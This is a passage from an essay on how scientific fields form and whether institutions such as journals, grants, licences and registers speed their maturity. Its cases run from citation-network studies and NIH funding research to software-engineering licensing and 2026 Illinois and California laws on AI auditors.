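The 2015 paper left out cold fusion and added nanotechnology and sustainability science, so all nine of its fields had joined up. Their sizes at that point varied widely, and sustainability science had 6,285 authors when it joined up. A funder therefore cannot tell from the number of authors whether a field has formed. Bettencourt and Kaiser also found that, near the joining point, each network resembled a chain of tight-knit groups with weak links between neighbours, so a few people who work with more than one group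 may be holding a young field together. Bettencourt and Kaiser called the evidence for a universal pattern "suggestive", which seems right for an estimate based on nine fields.

Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, tested the pattern without choosing fields by hand, using an algorithm to sort 189,000 condensed matter physics papers into 50 topics based only on the words in their titles and abstracts. In 22 topics, scattered groups joined into a loose tree and then into a dense component. In 17 they reached only the loose stage, and in nine they barely joined at all, which leaves two topics unaccounted for. When Citron and Way repeated the analysis with a second database, ten experimental topics that had looked poorly connected formed large components, probably because the first database had missed many of their papers.

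They concluded that the pattern holds for a large majority of topics. That is generous, since only 22 of the 50 went through every stage in the main database. They also warned that a topic without a dense network may still be well established, because researchers in some fields rarely collaborate outside their own group. Results can spread through published papers without coauthorship, as they did in cryptography after 1976.

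These studies all normally treat a link as permanent, so two people who wrote one paper together in 1993 still count as connected in 2015. When Citron and Way deleted links that coauthors had not renewed within two or five years, the large component grew much more slowly in some topics and never formed in others. Quantum computing hardly changed under the five-year rule, presumably because its researchers kept working together. Treating links as permanent can therefore make a young field look united when many of its members have stopped working together or left.

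Bettencourt and Kaiser hoped that policies to increase contact between scientists would speed up discovery. They attributed the collaboration in the networks to shared ideas, but a funder who pays for collaboration hopes that it will produce the ideas. Both could be true, as in the joint pattern, but their data show only the order of events.

### A simulation without discoveries

Sun, Kaur and colleagues (2012), in *Social Dynamics of Science*, used a simulation to test how much of field formation could happen without any discoveries. The simulation begins with one author, one paper and one discipline, and adds a paper at every step, sometimes written by a newcomer. The lead author finds partners by following links to past co-authors and then to those people's co-authors, and is more likely to follow links between people who have often worked together. The paper takes its main topic from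 the discipline that most of its authors share, and all of them then count as members of that discipline.

The simulation doesn't include new ideas or discoveries, and disciplines change only when the pattern of collaboration changes. From time to time the program picks a discipline and divides its authors into two clusters. If they collaborate more within the clusters than between them, the smaller cluster becomes a new discipline. The program also compares pairs of disciplines that have an author in common, and merges them if their members collaborate more across the two disciplines than within each one.

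Sun and colleagues compared six distributions from the simulation with records from three databases, and most of them closely matched. As in the real data, a few simulated disciplines attracted very many authors and papers while most stayed small. However, the simulation produced too many authors who belonged to a large number of disciplines. Sun and colleagues adjusted its three parameters separately for each database because no public source linked authors, papers and disciplines together.

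The simulation shows that collaboration alone can produce a few patterns in the size and overlap of disciplines, so those patterns are not enough to show that ideas create fields. But it does not rule out that ideas played a part in real fields. In 1977, for instance, a number theorist might have started working with a computer scientist because of the public-key papers. In the simulation, their partnership would count as the cause of a new discipline, even though a discovery had led to the partnership.

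Much of the answer is also built into the simulation, which defines a discipline as a group of collaborators, so ideas could never have come first. Sun and colleagues saw some support for the model in the journals of the American Physical Society, because the clustering of physicists' collaborations changed noticeably around the time new journals appeared. But they had used the journals to divide the physicists into clusters, so a new journal would change the measured clustering even if nobody changed their co-authors. A harder test would be to predict from past co-authorship which real disciplines would split, and when.

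Sun and colleagues more modestly described their model as a "purely social baseline" that others could use to measure the effect of discoveries. It is useful for this because if a field formed much sooner after a discovery than its earlier pattern of collaboration suggested, that would be some evidence for the concept-first view.

### Whether cognitive science ever became one field

Cognitive science's institutions have developed further than its ideas. It has had a journal and a society since the late 1970s, and universities offer degrees in it. It grew out of the "cognitive revolution" of the mid-twentieth century, when researchers in several disciplines began to study thinking as a kind of computation. According to *What happened to cognitive science?*, its advocates intended it to have a cohesive subject matter, complementary methods and integrated theories.

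In a 2019 article, Núñez, Allen and colleagues argued that cognitive science, a multidisciplinary programme, had failed to become a mature and coherent field. They used two measures based on publications, namely the departmental affiliations of authors in the field's journal and the work those authors cited, and two based on institutions, including what universities taught. They concluded that cognitive psychology had largely absorbed the field's research and that universities showed "a striking lack of curricular consensus".

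The finding about teaching is more relevant here. A curriculum sets out what every new member of a field has to know, so wide disagreement between curricula is fairly direct evidence that the field lacks a body of knowledge. This evidence is not conclusive, because departments also teach whatever their staff happen to know.

Psychologists' dominance of a journal they once shared with linguists, philosophers and computer scientists is evidence that the field lost conceptual separation, since an outsider could no longer easily distinguish its work from psychology. The field might still have gained maturity, because the remaining authors might agree with one another more than before. Núñez and colleagues treated a balance between disciplines as part of success because the founders had wanted one.

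Most of the published replies disputed this standard. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, defended a field with several approaches, and Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, treated variety as a strength. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, called it premature to argue for the field's end and wrote in his subtitle that the field should look like "neither a tree nor physics". Another reply, *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, accepted that the account might be accurate but argued that the field was "alive and well" on a path its founders had not expected.

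Others went further. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?'*, insisted that cognitive science was thriving in both research and education. Goldstone (2019), in *Becoming cognitive science*, argued that it already had a coherent and unique subject: what minds are, where they come from and how they work. Goldstone's claim is about shared questions, which are broad enough that two groups could both ask them and still reject each other's experiments.

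Goldrick, a linguist, later took the dominance of psychology as a symptom. He thought the underlying problem was that cognitive scientists had too narrow a view of how to understand the mind and brain, so inviting more linguists or philosophers to contribute would not be enough. If he is right, the field has too much agreement about methods, which is nearly the reverse of the original complaint. Both arguments start from much the same facts about who publishes in the journals.

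The critics have a good case that cognitive science did not fail as a place to do research, but a field can thrive in that way without being mature. Pluralists who say it should not aim for one integrated theory partly concede that it is not mature. Cognitive science is therefore reasonable evidence that a journal, a society and degree programmes do not reliably bring about integration, even after forty years. It also counts against a simple concept-first view, because the founders started with a shared idea. They perhaps lacked a shared result, which Franklin's followers had after he explained the Leyden jar.

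### Testing what an institution causes

The best way to test an institution's effects would be to assign journals and grants to fields at random, but nobody does this. The next best way is to find an event that changed some researchers' circumstances for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas, and compare those researchers with similar ones who were not affected.

Furman and Stern (2011) used this approach in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* to study shared collections of biological materials. Biologists often need the same cells or microbes as their predecessors to check or extend a result. Biological resource centres, which MIT News' *Research goes viral* describes as "living libraries", certify these materials and supply them to other scientists. A simple comparison of citations would overstate the centres' effect, because scientists are more likely to deposit materials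 from important discoveries, which others would have cited a lot anyway.

Furman and Stern therefore looked at materials that moved into a centre for outside reasons, after scientists had already published the research based on them. They compared the change in citations to those papers with the change for similar papers whose materials had not moved. Suppose citations to a paper fall from 10 to 9 a year after the move, while citations to a comparison paper fall from 10 to 6. The first paper's drop is smaller by three, so the estimated effect of the move is three extra citations a year. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that citations to both papers would have changed by the same amount if the materials had stayed where they were.

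They found that depositing materials led other researchers to build more on the earlier work. This is the most direct evidence here that an institution can cause one part of conceptual maturity, the production of results that later work builds on. Stern told MIT News that access to materials makes the next generation of results cheaper to produce and more precise. Researchers who can test a claim on the original cells also have a better chance of settling an argument about it.

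However, the discoveries existed before the move. A resource centre helps people use results, so it would have much less to offer a field that had none. It is also much narrower than a department or a licensing board, and it supplies physical materials that are hard to obtain elsewhere. Theoretical physicists don't need such materials to check a colleague's derivation. Critics as well as followers cite papers, so more citations do not necessarily mean more agreement.

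### After a leading scientist dies

Institutions can also protect ideas that deserve a challenge. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this in the life sciences by studying what happened after 452 eminent scientists died between 1975 and 2003, while still doing research. Their average age was 61, and about 41 per cent died suddenly.

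Azoulay and colleagues first had to define each scientist's subfields without using citations or collaboration, since both were among the outcomes they studied. They took the papers on which the scientist had been last author in the five years before death, because biology papers usually list the head of the laboratory last. For each paper, the PubMed database's matching software found others with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. For example, Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had led a 1998 study of how yeast forms spores. The software found 72 related papers, which became one small subfield. The 452 scientists had 3,076 subfields in total.

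The comparison group was 31,142 subfields around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. Each paper appeared in the same journal and year as one by a scientist who died, and had a similar number of authors and citations and a lead scientist of similar age. Publication in the two groups followed the same trend until the deaths, which is the main reason to trust the comparison. The counts leave out the eminent scientists' own papers, so a decline after a death could not simply be the loss of that scientist's own papers.

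After a leading scientist died, their former co-authors published less in the subfield. Everyone else published more, by an average of 8.6 per cent relative to the comparison group, according to a working-paper version of the study by Azoulay and colleagues. Activity in both groups of subfields had peaked about two years before the death, and it then fell more slowly in those that had lost a leader.

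Most of the extra papers came from researchers in other subfields, not from the rivals already working in the subfield, whom Azoulay and colleagues had expected to take over. The newcomers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers. A field with a famous leader may therefore miss some good work while the leader is alive.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept people out by controlling grants or journals. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who died sat on a review panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure. After a star's death, surviving colleagues could sometimes still limit entry. Fewer outsiders entered when those colleagues had influence over funding or publication, and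 possibly when the subfield had a narrow set of methods or an especially tight-knit group of collaborators.

That last finding, which they call suggestive, complicates the network studies. Bettencourt and Kaiser took dense collaboration as a sign that a field had formed around shared ideas, but it may also discourage outsiders with different ideas. If so, a funder who builds a close community early could help its members agree and also make them harder to correct. This resembles the story in which a journal's first editors delay agreement by excluding their rivals, except that here the outsiders may stay away without being excluded.

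Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their results to other kinds of science, such as pure mathematics or particle physics, where researchers collaborate differently. The subfields they studied also belong to an established science with a well-developed system of grants and posts. In a field with twenty members, the death of its leader might scatter the others instead of attracting newcomers. The study measures the effect of removing one dominant person from a settled area, which differs considerably from the effect of founding a journal in an unsettled one.

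### What money can redirect

A donor who wants to start a new field usually has to persuade researchers to leave another. The economist Kyle Myers estimated how much this costs by studying NIH calls for proposals on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children. Each call offered about $2–3 million. He measured how closely each scientist's past publications matched the topic and looked at who applied.

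The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a topic were far more likely to apply for funding to study it, an effect about 100 times larger than for those at the 80th percentile. More money also attracted more applicants, but its effect was small by comparison. Most applicants were already working on something close to the call's topic.

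From these choices Myers estimated how much money would compensate scientists for changing direction. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a summary of his findings, Myers (2019) put the price of a 30 per cent change in a scientist's work at roughly $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a change of one standard deviation, which he considered small, required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The two figures use different units and are not directly comparable. Both are high, but both depend on his model of how scientists weigh money against inconvenience.

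He also compared scientists who won these grants with scientists who lost. Winners tend to have better proposals, so he used the way the NIH allocates money to compare proposals of the same quality. Panels of specialists judge the proposals, which then compete for money within institutes that each cover a group of diseases. In a given year, one institute may run out of money while another can still fund an equally good proposal. Comparing scientists separated only by this luck shows the effect of the grant itself.

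The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but Myers found that both effects faded after four to five years. The grants moved people into a subject only temporarily. This is a problem for the institution-first pattern, which depends on researchers staying long enough to argue, train students and settle on methods. The finding fits what happened at the materials laboratories of the 1960s, where block grants paid for much research that reviewers later judged not to be about materials.

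*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), the final version of the study, found that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, whose output could more than cover the extra cost. Myers also pointed out in 2019 that almost no funder pays scientists simply to retrain, because grants nearly always have to produce results. A scientist who needs two years to learn a new subject therefore has to hide the cost in another budget or stay in their current field.

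Myers's price applies to people who already have careers in American biomedicine. It should be lower for students, who have less to give up, and for researchers with poor prospects in their current field, like the German physiologists who moved into philosophy when there were no chairs open in physiology. The Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute gained from hiring people to work on ethics full time and training graduate students, instead of only offering grants to busy doctors. A permanent post also lasts longer than a grant, so the fading that Myers found may be a poor guide to the effects of chairs or departments.

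Job security also seems to affect how researchers use the money. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked a nationally representative sample of academics how a hypothetical grant, whose size and length varied at random, would change their research. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Larger and longer grants both made them care less about speed. A donor who wants untenured researchers to attempt something difficult may therefore have to offer more than a longer grant. However, academics may use a real grant differently from how they say they would use a hypothetical one.

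### Collaboration and citation without agreement

None of these studies measures conceptual maturity directly. Researchers in a field might often write papers together, constantly cite the same founding experiment and attract newcomers every year, while half of them think the experiment is the model for all future work and the other half think it is a mistake that should not be repeated. The field would score well on collaboration, citation and entry even though its members disagree about its most important result. Mathematicians who work alone but accept one another's proofs would score poorly even though they agree. Co-authorship can show how separate two neighbouring groups are, as with AI safety and AI ethics, but not how mature their ideas are.

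Curricula are a closer measure, because teachers have to decide what students should treat as settled. Núñez and colleagues used them to study cognitive science, and the study of medical ethics syllabi did much the same for bioethics. But curricula, like textbooks, exist only where a field already has courses.

Researchers could also examine how papers use earlier findings. If authors in 1990 defend a result at length and authors in 2000 mention it in half a sentence, the field probably accepted it in between. This method would track the history of ideas more closely than counting co-authors, although authors may also stop defending a result out of habit.

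The experiments on cause would also need to study groups instead of individuals. Myers could compare scientists who won funding with those who didn't because budget limits separated people whose proposals were equally good. But he observed individual scientists, and agreement can only be measured across a group. A direct test of the institution-first pattern would need whole subfields that gained or lost posts for budgetary reasons unrelated to the quality of their work, and a record of whether their members later accepted one another's results.

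## Licensing and registration: software engineers, cybersecurity workers and AI auditors

A licensing exam needs agreed right answers, so if a field can be recognized too early, the harm should be most obvious in licensing. Software engineers argued about licensing in the late 1990s, and cybersecurity specialists did in the 2010s. In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws about people who audit AI systems, a job with even less settled methods.

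### Software engineers

In 1993 the two main computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, began working together to make software engineering a profession. Their projects included writing down its body of knowledge, recommending a curriculum and drafting a code of ethics. In about 1998 the Texas board that licenses engineers asked them to help design an exam. The ACM's council came out against licensing in May 1999. The ACM (2002) later explained that the council thought licensing "premature" and doubted that it would make software more reliable. In June 2000 the ACM left the joint committee because the Texas request was taking over the committee's work.

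When an ACM panel asked the Texas board why it wanted to license software engineers, the board replied, "To assure the public safety." According to *Not Now, Not Like This* in Communications of the ACM, the panel then considered whether any test could identify people whose programs would never endanger the public, and agreed that nobody knew how to write one. Programmers had no equivalent of the codes that structural engineers use to check a building, and no vocabulary rich enough to discuss whether a program's structure was sound.

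Even licensed doctors don't meet the standard of "never endanger". A fairer question would have been whether licensed programmers would write safer software on average than unlicensed ones. The panel might well have given the same answer, since an exam can only select for safe practice if its authors know which practices are safe.

The ACM also objected to the particular licence on offer. The law required licensed software engineers to become Professional Engineers, which meant taking exams in subjects like fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The Texas scheme applied to consultants but not to the employees of companies that made safety-critical systems, so it would not have covered most of the people whose mistakes could kill someone.

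Some council members also suspected a fight over territory. In Canada, two engineering bodies had sued the Memorial University of Newfoundland for running a software engineering programme outside its engineering college. Traditional engineering was attracting fewer people than programming, and organisations that depended on licensing fees stood to gain from licensing programmers. Abbott's theory of competing professions fits this dispute well, and it also applies to the ACM, which had its own members to protect.

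The panel was not unanimous. Some members thought that states would license software engineers whatever the ACM did, so the ACM should help them do it well. Some hoped that starting the licensing process would itself make the field mature, which is the institution-first view. The council, with no more evidence than the minority had, decided that the possible harm outweighed any possible good, and that the ACM's help would falsely reassure people that someone knew how to guarantee safety.

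Cem Kaner, a professor of software engineering and a lawyer who had served on another ACM panel, worried more that a licensing exam could freeze the field's ideas. In *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"* (2003), he noted that the IEEE Computer Society's guide to the body of knowledge covered "generally accepted" practices and left out advanced and experimental ones. He argued that if the guide became the basis of a licensing exam, courts would probably treat it as the standard for malpractice. A programmer who followed it could defend a bad result, while one who used a better but newer method would have to explain why. Engineers would then have a legal reason to use methods that many of them had chosen not to adopt.

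Kaner also gave figures for the consensus behind the guide. About 500 people had taken part in its development, and just over 300 of the 340 who voted approved it. That is nearly 90 per cent, but Kaner himself had stayed out of the process because he thought the document poor and expected to have no influence. If other critics did the same, the vote exaggerated the agreement. (Kaner was not neutral either. He knew the sections on testing and quality best, and he disliked the document-heavy methods they endorsed.)

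One of Kaner's readers replied that licensing was overdue, because without it companies would treat programming as a commodity and move the work to India. This argument is about programmers' income, and its strength doesn't depend on whether they agree on anything. Kaner answered that the guide would encourage outsourcing, because heavily documented work is easier to divide between distant companies.

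The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes exams for the US state licensing boards, first offered one in software engineering in 2013. In 2018 it announced that it would drop the exam after April 2019. Only 81 people had taken it in five sittings, though the United States had more than a million software developers.

Most states let engineers who work for a company practise without a licence, so very few programmers needed to sit the exam. The low number of candidates therefore does not prove that the ACM was right about the state of knowledge. It also meant that nobody could find out whether licensing would have made the field mature or, as Kaner argued, stopped it from developing. A committee was able to agree on exam questions, but this does not show that the people who passed wrote safer software. Work on the body of knowledge continued anyway, and the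 IEEE Computer Society published new editions of the guide in 2014 and 2024, so a field can evidently write down what it knows without tying it to a licence.

### Cybersecurity workers

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security paid for a study of whether to professionalise cybersecurity. The resulting National Research Council report, *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013), concluded that the field was too young and changed too fast for the rigid rules that usually come with professional status, and that it was too diverse to be one profession. The report advised officials to consider each occupation within cybersecurity separately, and set three conditions an occupation would have to meet to be professionalised.

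1. *It has well-defined and stable characteristics.* These include stable requirements for knowledge and skills, stable roles and boundaries with other occupations, well-defined career ladders and agreed ethical standards.
2. *Its workforce has deficiencies that professionalisation could help to remedy.* There should be credible evidence of them, such as poor skills, doubts about whether practitioners are legitimate, or concerns about accountability.
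3. *The benefits outweigh the costs.* Entry requirements may reduce the supply of workers, and a credential may give employers false certainty about who is best for a job. Standards may also be out of date by the time anyone agrees on them, or discourage workers from learning anything newer.

These conditions come close to a concept-first rule for licensing, in which an occupation's knowledge has to settle before its legal status changes. But the committee also suggested that governments could encourage voluntary credentials in the meantime. This option matters because, if training schools and associations help to stabilise an occupation's knowledge, a government that waits for stability before supporting either could wait a very long time.

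The National Research Council committee relied mainly on three workshops, where it heard "almost every imaginable point of view". Its conditions are therefore the considered judgement of eight people, who did not compare occupations that had professionalised early with others that had waited. The committee also left out the part of its assignment on ways to assess workers' performance, because the subject had not come up at the workshops. A credential gives useful information only if it predicts performance, so the committee had little to say about how to tell whether an exam works.

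Franklin Reeder, who had reviewed a draft of the report, disagreed with its conclusion. He had co-written a 2010 study that called for more rigorous credentials, and in FedTech's *The Case for Professionalizing Cybersecurity* (2014) he called waiting for the field to stabilise "a dangerous notion". He wrote that the United States was short of between 30,000 and 100,000 cybersecurity workers, and that tens of thousands of people claimed to be competent but employers found it hard to tell which of them were. He added that people might have made the same case for delay about medicine in the early twentieth century.

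Reeder was right that waiting has a drawback. Employers who can't judge candidates still have to hire someone, and the public suffers if they choose badly. But the shortage supports the committee's position, because an entry requirement would have excluded some workers when employers already had too few. Reeder's comparison with medicine needs evidence that licensing improved the treatment doctors gave, and he offered none. American states had also been licensing doctors for decades by then, so medicine is a poor example of a profession still deciding whether to start licensing.

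Reeder and the committee disagreed on fairly little in practice. Reeder advised organisations to follow basic security practices, build security into new systems, automate monitoring, and hire people who had shown practical experience in the role. He also wanted them to support better credentials, modelled on a scheme to measure the job performance of people who operate electricity grids. Grid operation is a single well-defined occupation, which is what the committee had recommended starting with.

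Governments have since mostly taken the voluntary route. The British government funded a *Cyber Security Body of Knowledge*, which academics published in 2019. It then supported a new UK Cyber Security Council, which received a royal charter in 2022 and in 2023 began to award chartered titles for individual specialisms, starting with a few. Employers can still hire people without a title. Britain's sequence of steps is close to what the American committee had advised, though Britain took them while the technology was still changing.

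In 2017, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a catalogue of cybersecurity roles and the skills they need. The Defense Department had required certifications for many of its own security staff since the 2000s, well before the committee reported. Singapore went further in 2022 and began to license firms that test clients' defences by attacking them or that monitor clients' systems for intrusions. It licenses only these two services, not everyone who works in cybersecurity. Comparing these approaches could eventually show which works, but it would require a good measure of how secure each country's organisations are.

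### Laws for a job that barely exists

An AI auditor is an outside person or organisation that assesses an AI system or its developer on somebody else's behalf. In 2026 Illinois and California passed three laws that each give auditors a different kind of recognition. Illinois requires certain companies to buy an audit, while one Californian law restricts who may sell audits and the other offers a voluntary mark of expertise. The British government has published a plan but has not made auditing compulsory.

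| Measure | Status | Who may audit | Against what standard | Does the standard exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; annual audits from 2028 | An independent third party with "demonstrated competence" | The law's own requirements, using "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Yes for auditing in general, no for judging the risk of an advanced model |
| California AB 1405 | Law; registration compulsory from 2029 | Anyone who registers, with no exam | Widely recognised industry standards, where appropriate ones are available | Only in part |
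| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 2028 | State-designated organisations, though others may also audit | Methods that each applicant proposes, which the state will judge by its own criteria | The criteria do not exist yet |
| UK roadmap | Government plan of September 2025 | Anyone | None imposed; a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework are planned | Not when the plan appeared |

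Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train general-purpose models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of serious harm to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. From 1 January 2028, each company must hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has met these requirements.

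The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in the safety of such models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, and must report any material deviations from the law. But the company can redact the public version of the report, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version, so officials may be unable to check the auditor's work properly.

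An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework without judging whether the framework is sound. Suppose the company has promised to withhold any model that scores above 60 per cent on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. The auditor can check whether the company ran the test, what the model scored and whether the company kept its promise, without deciding whether the test measures the danger or whether 60 per cent is a sensible limit. Accountants have long checked whether organisations follow their written procedures, so the law can rely on accountants' body of knowledge where AI safety researchers have not yet settled their own.

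Existing AI standards have a similar limit. The International Organization for Standardization published a standard for managing AI within an organisation in 2023, and requirements for the bodies that certify compliance with it in 2025. An auditor can use these to judge whether a company has sensible procedures and follows them. They do not include an agreed way to test whether a particular model would escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon.

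California's governor signed both of the state's laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before selling or conducting an audit of the internal controls needed to comply with state law on AI. To register, an auditor must supply business details, any relevant certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The auditor must assign people who collectively have the necessary knowledge and skills, but doesn't have to pass an exam or show that anyone has tested those skills. The state can remove auditors who break the rules.

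Legislators weakened the register's requirements as the bill progressed. An earlier version required auditors to describe their methods in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether they followed recognised standards. The final version requires only references to any standards the auditor applies. Auditors also no longer have to supply documents to support claims about the accuracy of their methods, and need only describe the basis for those claims. The final text allows for the possibility that suitable standards may not exist, since auditors must follow them only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This accurately reflects the state of the field, but it leaves the agency with little to enforce beyond independence and paperwork.

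The other Californian law was originally meant to fill this gap. According to *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for advanced safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could have enough expertise for health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI, and noted that standards organisations usually bring together thousands of experts over many years. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, preferred a standing commission to technical rules in statute, which might be obsolete before they took effect.

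The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) drops the commission and instead requires an existing state agency to write, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants will propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency will consider their expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers do not have to hire any of these organisations. Ramos reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the governor's office called the two laws the nation's first standards for independent AI audits. The laws set rules for auditors' conduct, but neither contains a technical standard for judging an AI system.

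The British government's roadmap, published in September 2025, was more cautious still. It proposed that a group of interested organisations draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who provide AI assurance, a broader term that covers evaluating AI systems and giving others reason to trust them. These might later support a professional certificate or register. The government also promised 11 million pounds for new assurance methods. Britain therefore planned to develop the profession's standards and methods before certifying or registering anyone, while California will have a compulsory register even if such standards and methods aren't ready.

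### The Research Council's conditions applied to AI auditing

The American committee wrote its conditions for cybersecurity, but they cover what any government should want to know before it gives an occupation legal status. AI auditing fails most of the tests of stability.

- *Stable knowledge and skills*: not met for judging a model's dangers. Auditors can borrow established methods for checking internal controls, but the standards mentioned in AB 1405 may not exist for the system they are auditing.
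- *Stable roles and boundaries*: not met. An auditor might be an accountant who checks whether a company followed its procedures, or a computer scientist who tries to make a model misbehave. The laws use "audit" and "assessment" for work that needs very different skills.
- *Career ladders*: little sign of any. None of the three laws describes a route from trainee to lead auditor, and Illinois does not require the lead auditor who signs the report to hold any particular qualification.
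- *Ethical standards*: partly met. The laws largely agree about financial independence, and accountants already have a detailed code. Britain's plan to draft a code suggests that AI auditors did not yet have one of their own.
- *Deficiencies in the workforce*: met for accountability, but harder to judge for skills. A letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups described the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent". If so, there is hardly a workforce to assess.

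The groups behind the letter have an interest in the outcome, because they represent companies that auditors would inspect. But supporters of the bills described similar gaps. The Alliance for Secure AI told the committee that there were no reliable standards for who was qualified to test advanced AI. Since opponents and supporters agree that standards are lacking, the claim is reasonable to believe.

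California's register should hardly reduce the supply of auditors, since almost anyone can join it, but buyers can learn little from it about who is competent for the same reason. Illinois requires relevant experience, which is more informative but may leave only a handful of eligible firms in 2028. That could be enough at first, because few companies meet the revenue and computing thresholds.

Any technical standard is at serious risk of becoming obsolete, since developers could release several generations of models before California's register opens. The Californian laws reduce this risk by leaving methods out of the statutes, and SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. The laws are therefore less likely to lock in a bad method, which Kaner feared would happen in software. But a law that leaves out methods to avoid becoming obsolete cannot also help the public identify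 good auditors.

By the committee's conditions, a general licence for AI auditors would be premature. Those conditions count less against Illinois's law, because they concern restrictions on who may do a job, and the law mainly requires companies to be audited. A government can reasonably require audits while admitting that auditors are still learning, provided it doesn't treat a clean report as proof of safety.

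### Demand for auditors and trust in them

For two years, California's legislators considered audit requirements in several bills, including an early version of the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, but by July 2026 they had enacted none. The committee's analysis suggested that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who could audit and how. But without a legal requirement, few companies have a reason to pay for an audit, and few auditors earn enough to develop those rules. Wilensky's sequence of school, association and then licence does not solve this problem if nobody can make a living from auditing.

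Illinois's audit requirement could, over several years, lead to shared auditing methods that no committee could have written in 2026. From 2028 every large developer must buy an audit each year, which gives auditing firms a steady income for hiring and training. Each report must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, and the developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days. Rival firms can then compare methods, copy the better ones and criticise the rest. By 1 January 2029, and every year after that, a state agency must also report on AI incidents and recommend any changes to the law.

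Anthropic, an AI company, made a similar argument in 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It expected some outside testing to become a legal requirement, but thought nobody yet knew the right standards and that the way to learn was to build a prototype and study the results. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory testing modelled on aviation, although the framework that proposed this also asked the government to help create standards for evaluators and explore licensing them.

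American bioethics only moderately supports this hope, because pressure from courts and accreditors seems to have produced committees and courses more reliably than agreement. In Illinois, redactions may also hide the details that rival auditors would most need. Because the audits check compliance, auditing firms may become very good at checking paperwork while learning little about how to measure a model's dangers.

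Accountants could end up doing most AI audits. Under AB 1405, licensed accountants who follow their own professional rules automatically satisfy many of the register's requirements on reports and independence. They have exams, a code of conduct and established firms, none of which AI safety researchers can match. AI safety researchers may persuade governments to require audits and then lose the work to accountants, much as Drexler lost nanotechnology funding to chemists. That would be reasonable for checking internal controls, but bad if officials assumed that the same firms had tested whether a model was safe.

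That kind of misplaced trust is the main danger of early recognition, as the ACM argued about software. California's website must state that registration is not an endorsement. But auditors must also display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits, and a customer is more likely to see the advertising than the website. Under SB 813, if a customer sues a company for harm, the company can cite an audit that followed a state-identified standard, and the court must treat the audit as relevant, though not conclusive. An audit may therefore have legal value before anyone has shown that it finds dangerous faults.

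Experience alone will be slow to show which auditors are competent, because the disasters these laws are meant to prevent are rare. Suppose one of 50 companies has a fault that would lead to a catastrophe if left alone. An auditor who approved all 50 without checking any of them would be right 49 times. A careful auditor who found the fault and got it fixed would have no disaster to point to as proof. Customers could not easily tell the two auditors apart by their records, and some would prefer the less demanding one.

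Regulators could test auditors more directly by planting faults in a model or a set of company records and counting how many the auditors found. The cybersecurity committee never carried out this kind of performance assessment. Such a test would also let a government begin with a narrow certificate for finding particular faults, without claiming that the holder could judge AI safety in general. Some faults are much harder to plant realistically than others, so a good score would be informative only about the kinds of fault in the test.

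The audits Illinois requires could provide a cheaper check. If two firms independently audited the same developer and reported similar deviations, their methods would be at least consistent, though both might miss the same dangers. If their findings hardly overlapped, it would be too early to license anyone based on those methods. The law requires only one auditor a year, so the state or a donor would have to pay for the second.

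## AI safety's institutions: people, money and venues

The 2026 laws recognise auditors, who do one narrow job within AI safety. By then, the wider field had spent two decades gaining institutes, grants, university centres and government bodies.

| Recognition | Early example | Date | Why someone could choose another date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | It studied many risks besides AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) opened in 2000, but turned to AI risk only around 2005 |
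| Large grant | Elon Musk's $10 million to the Future of Life Institute | 2015 | Small donors had supported MIRI for years |
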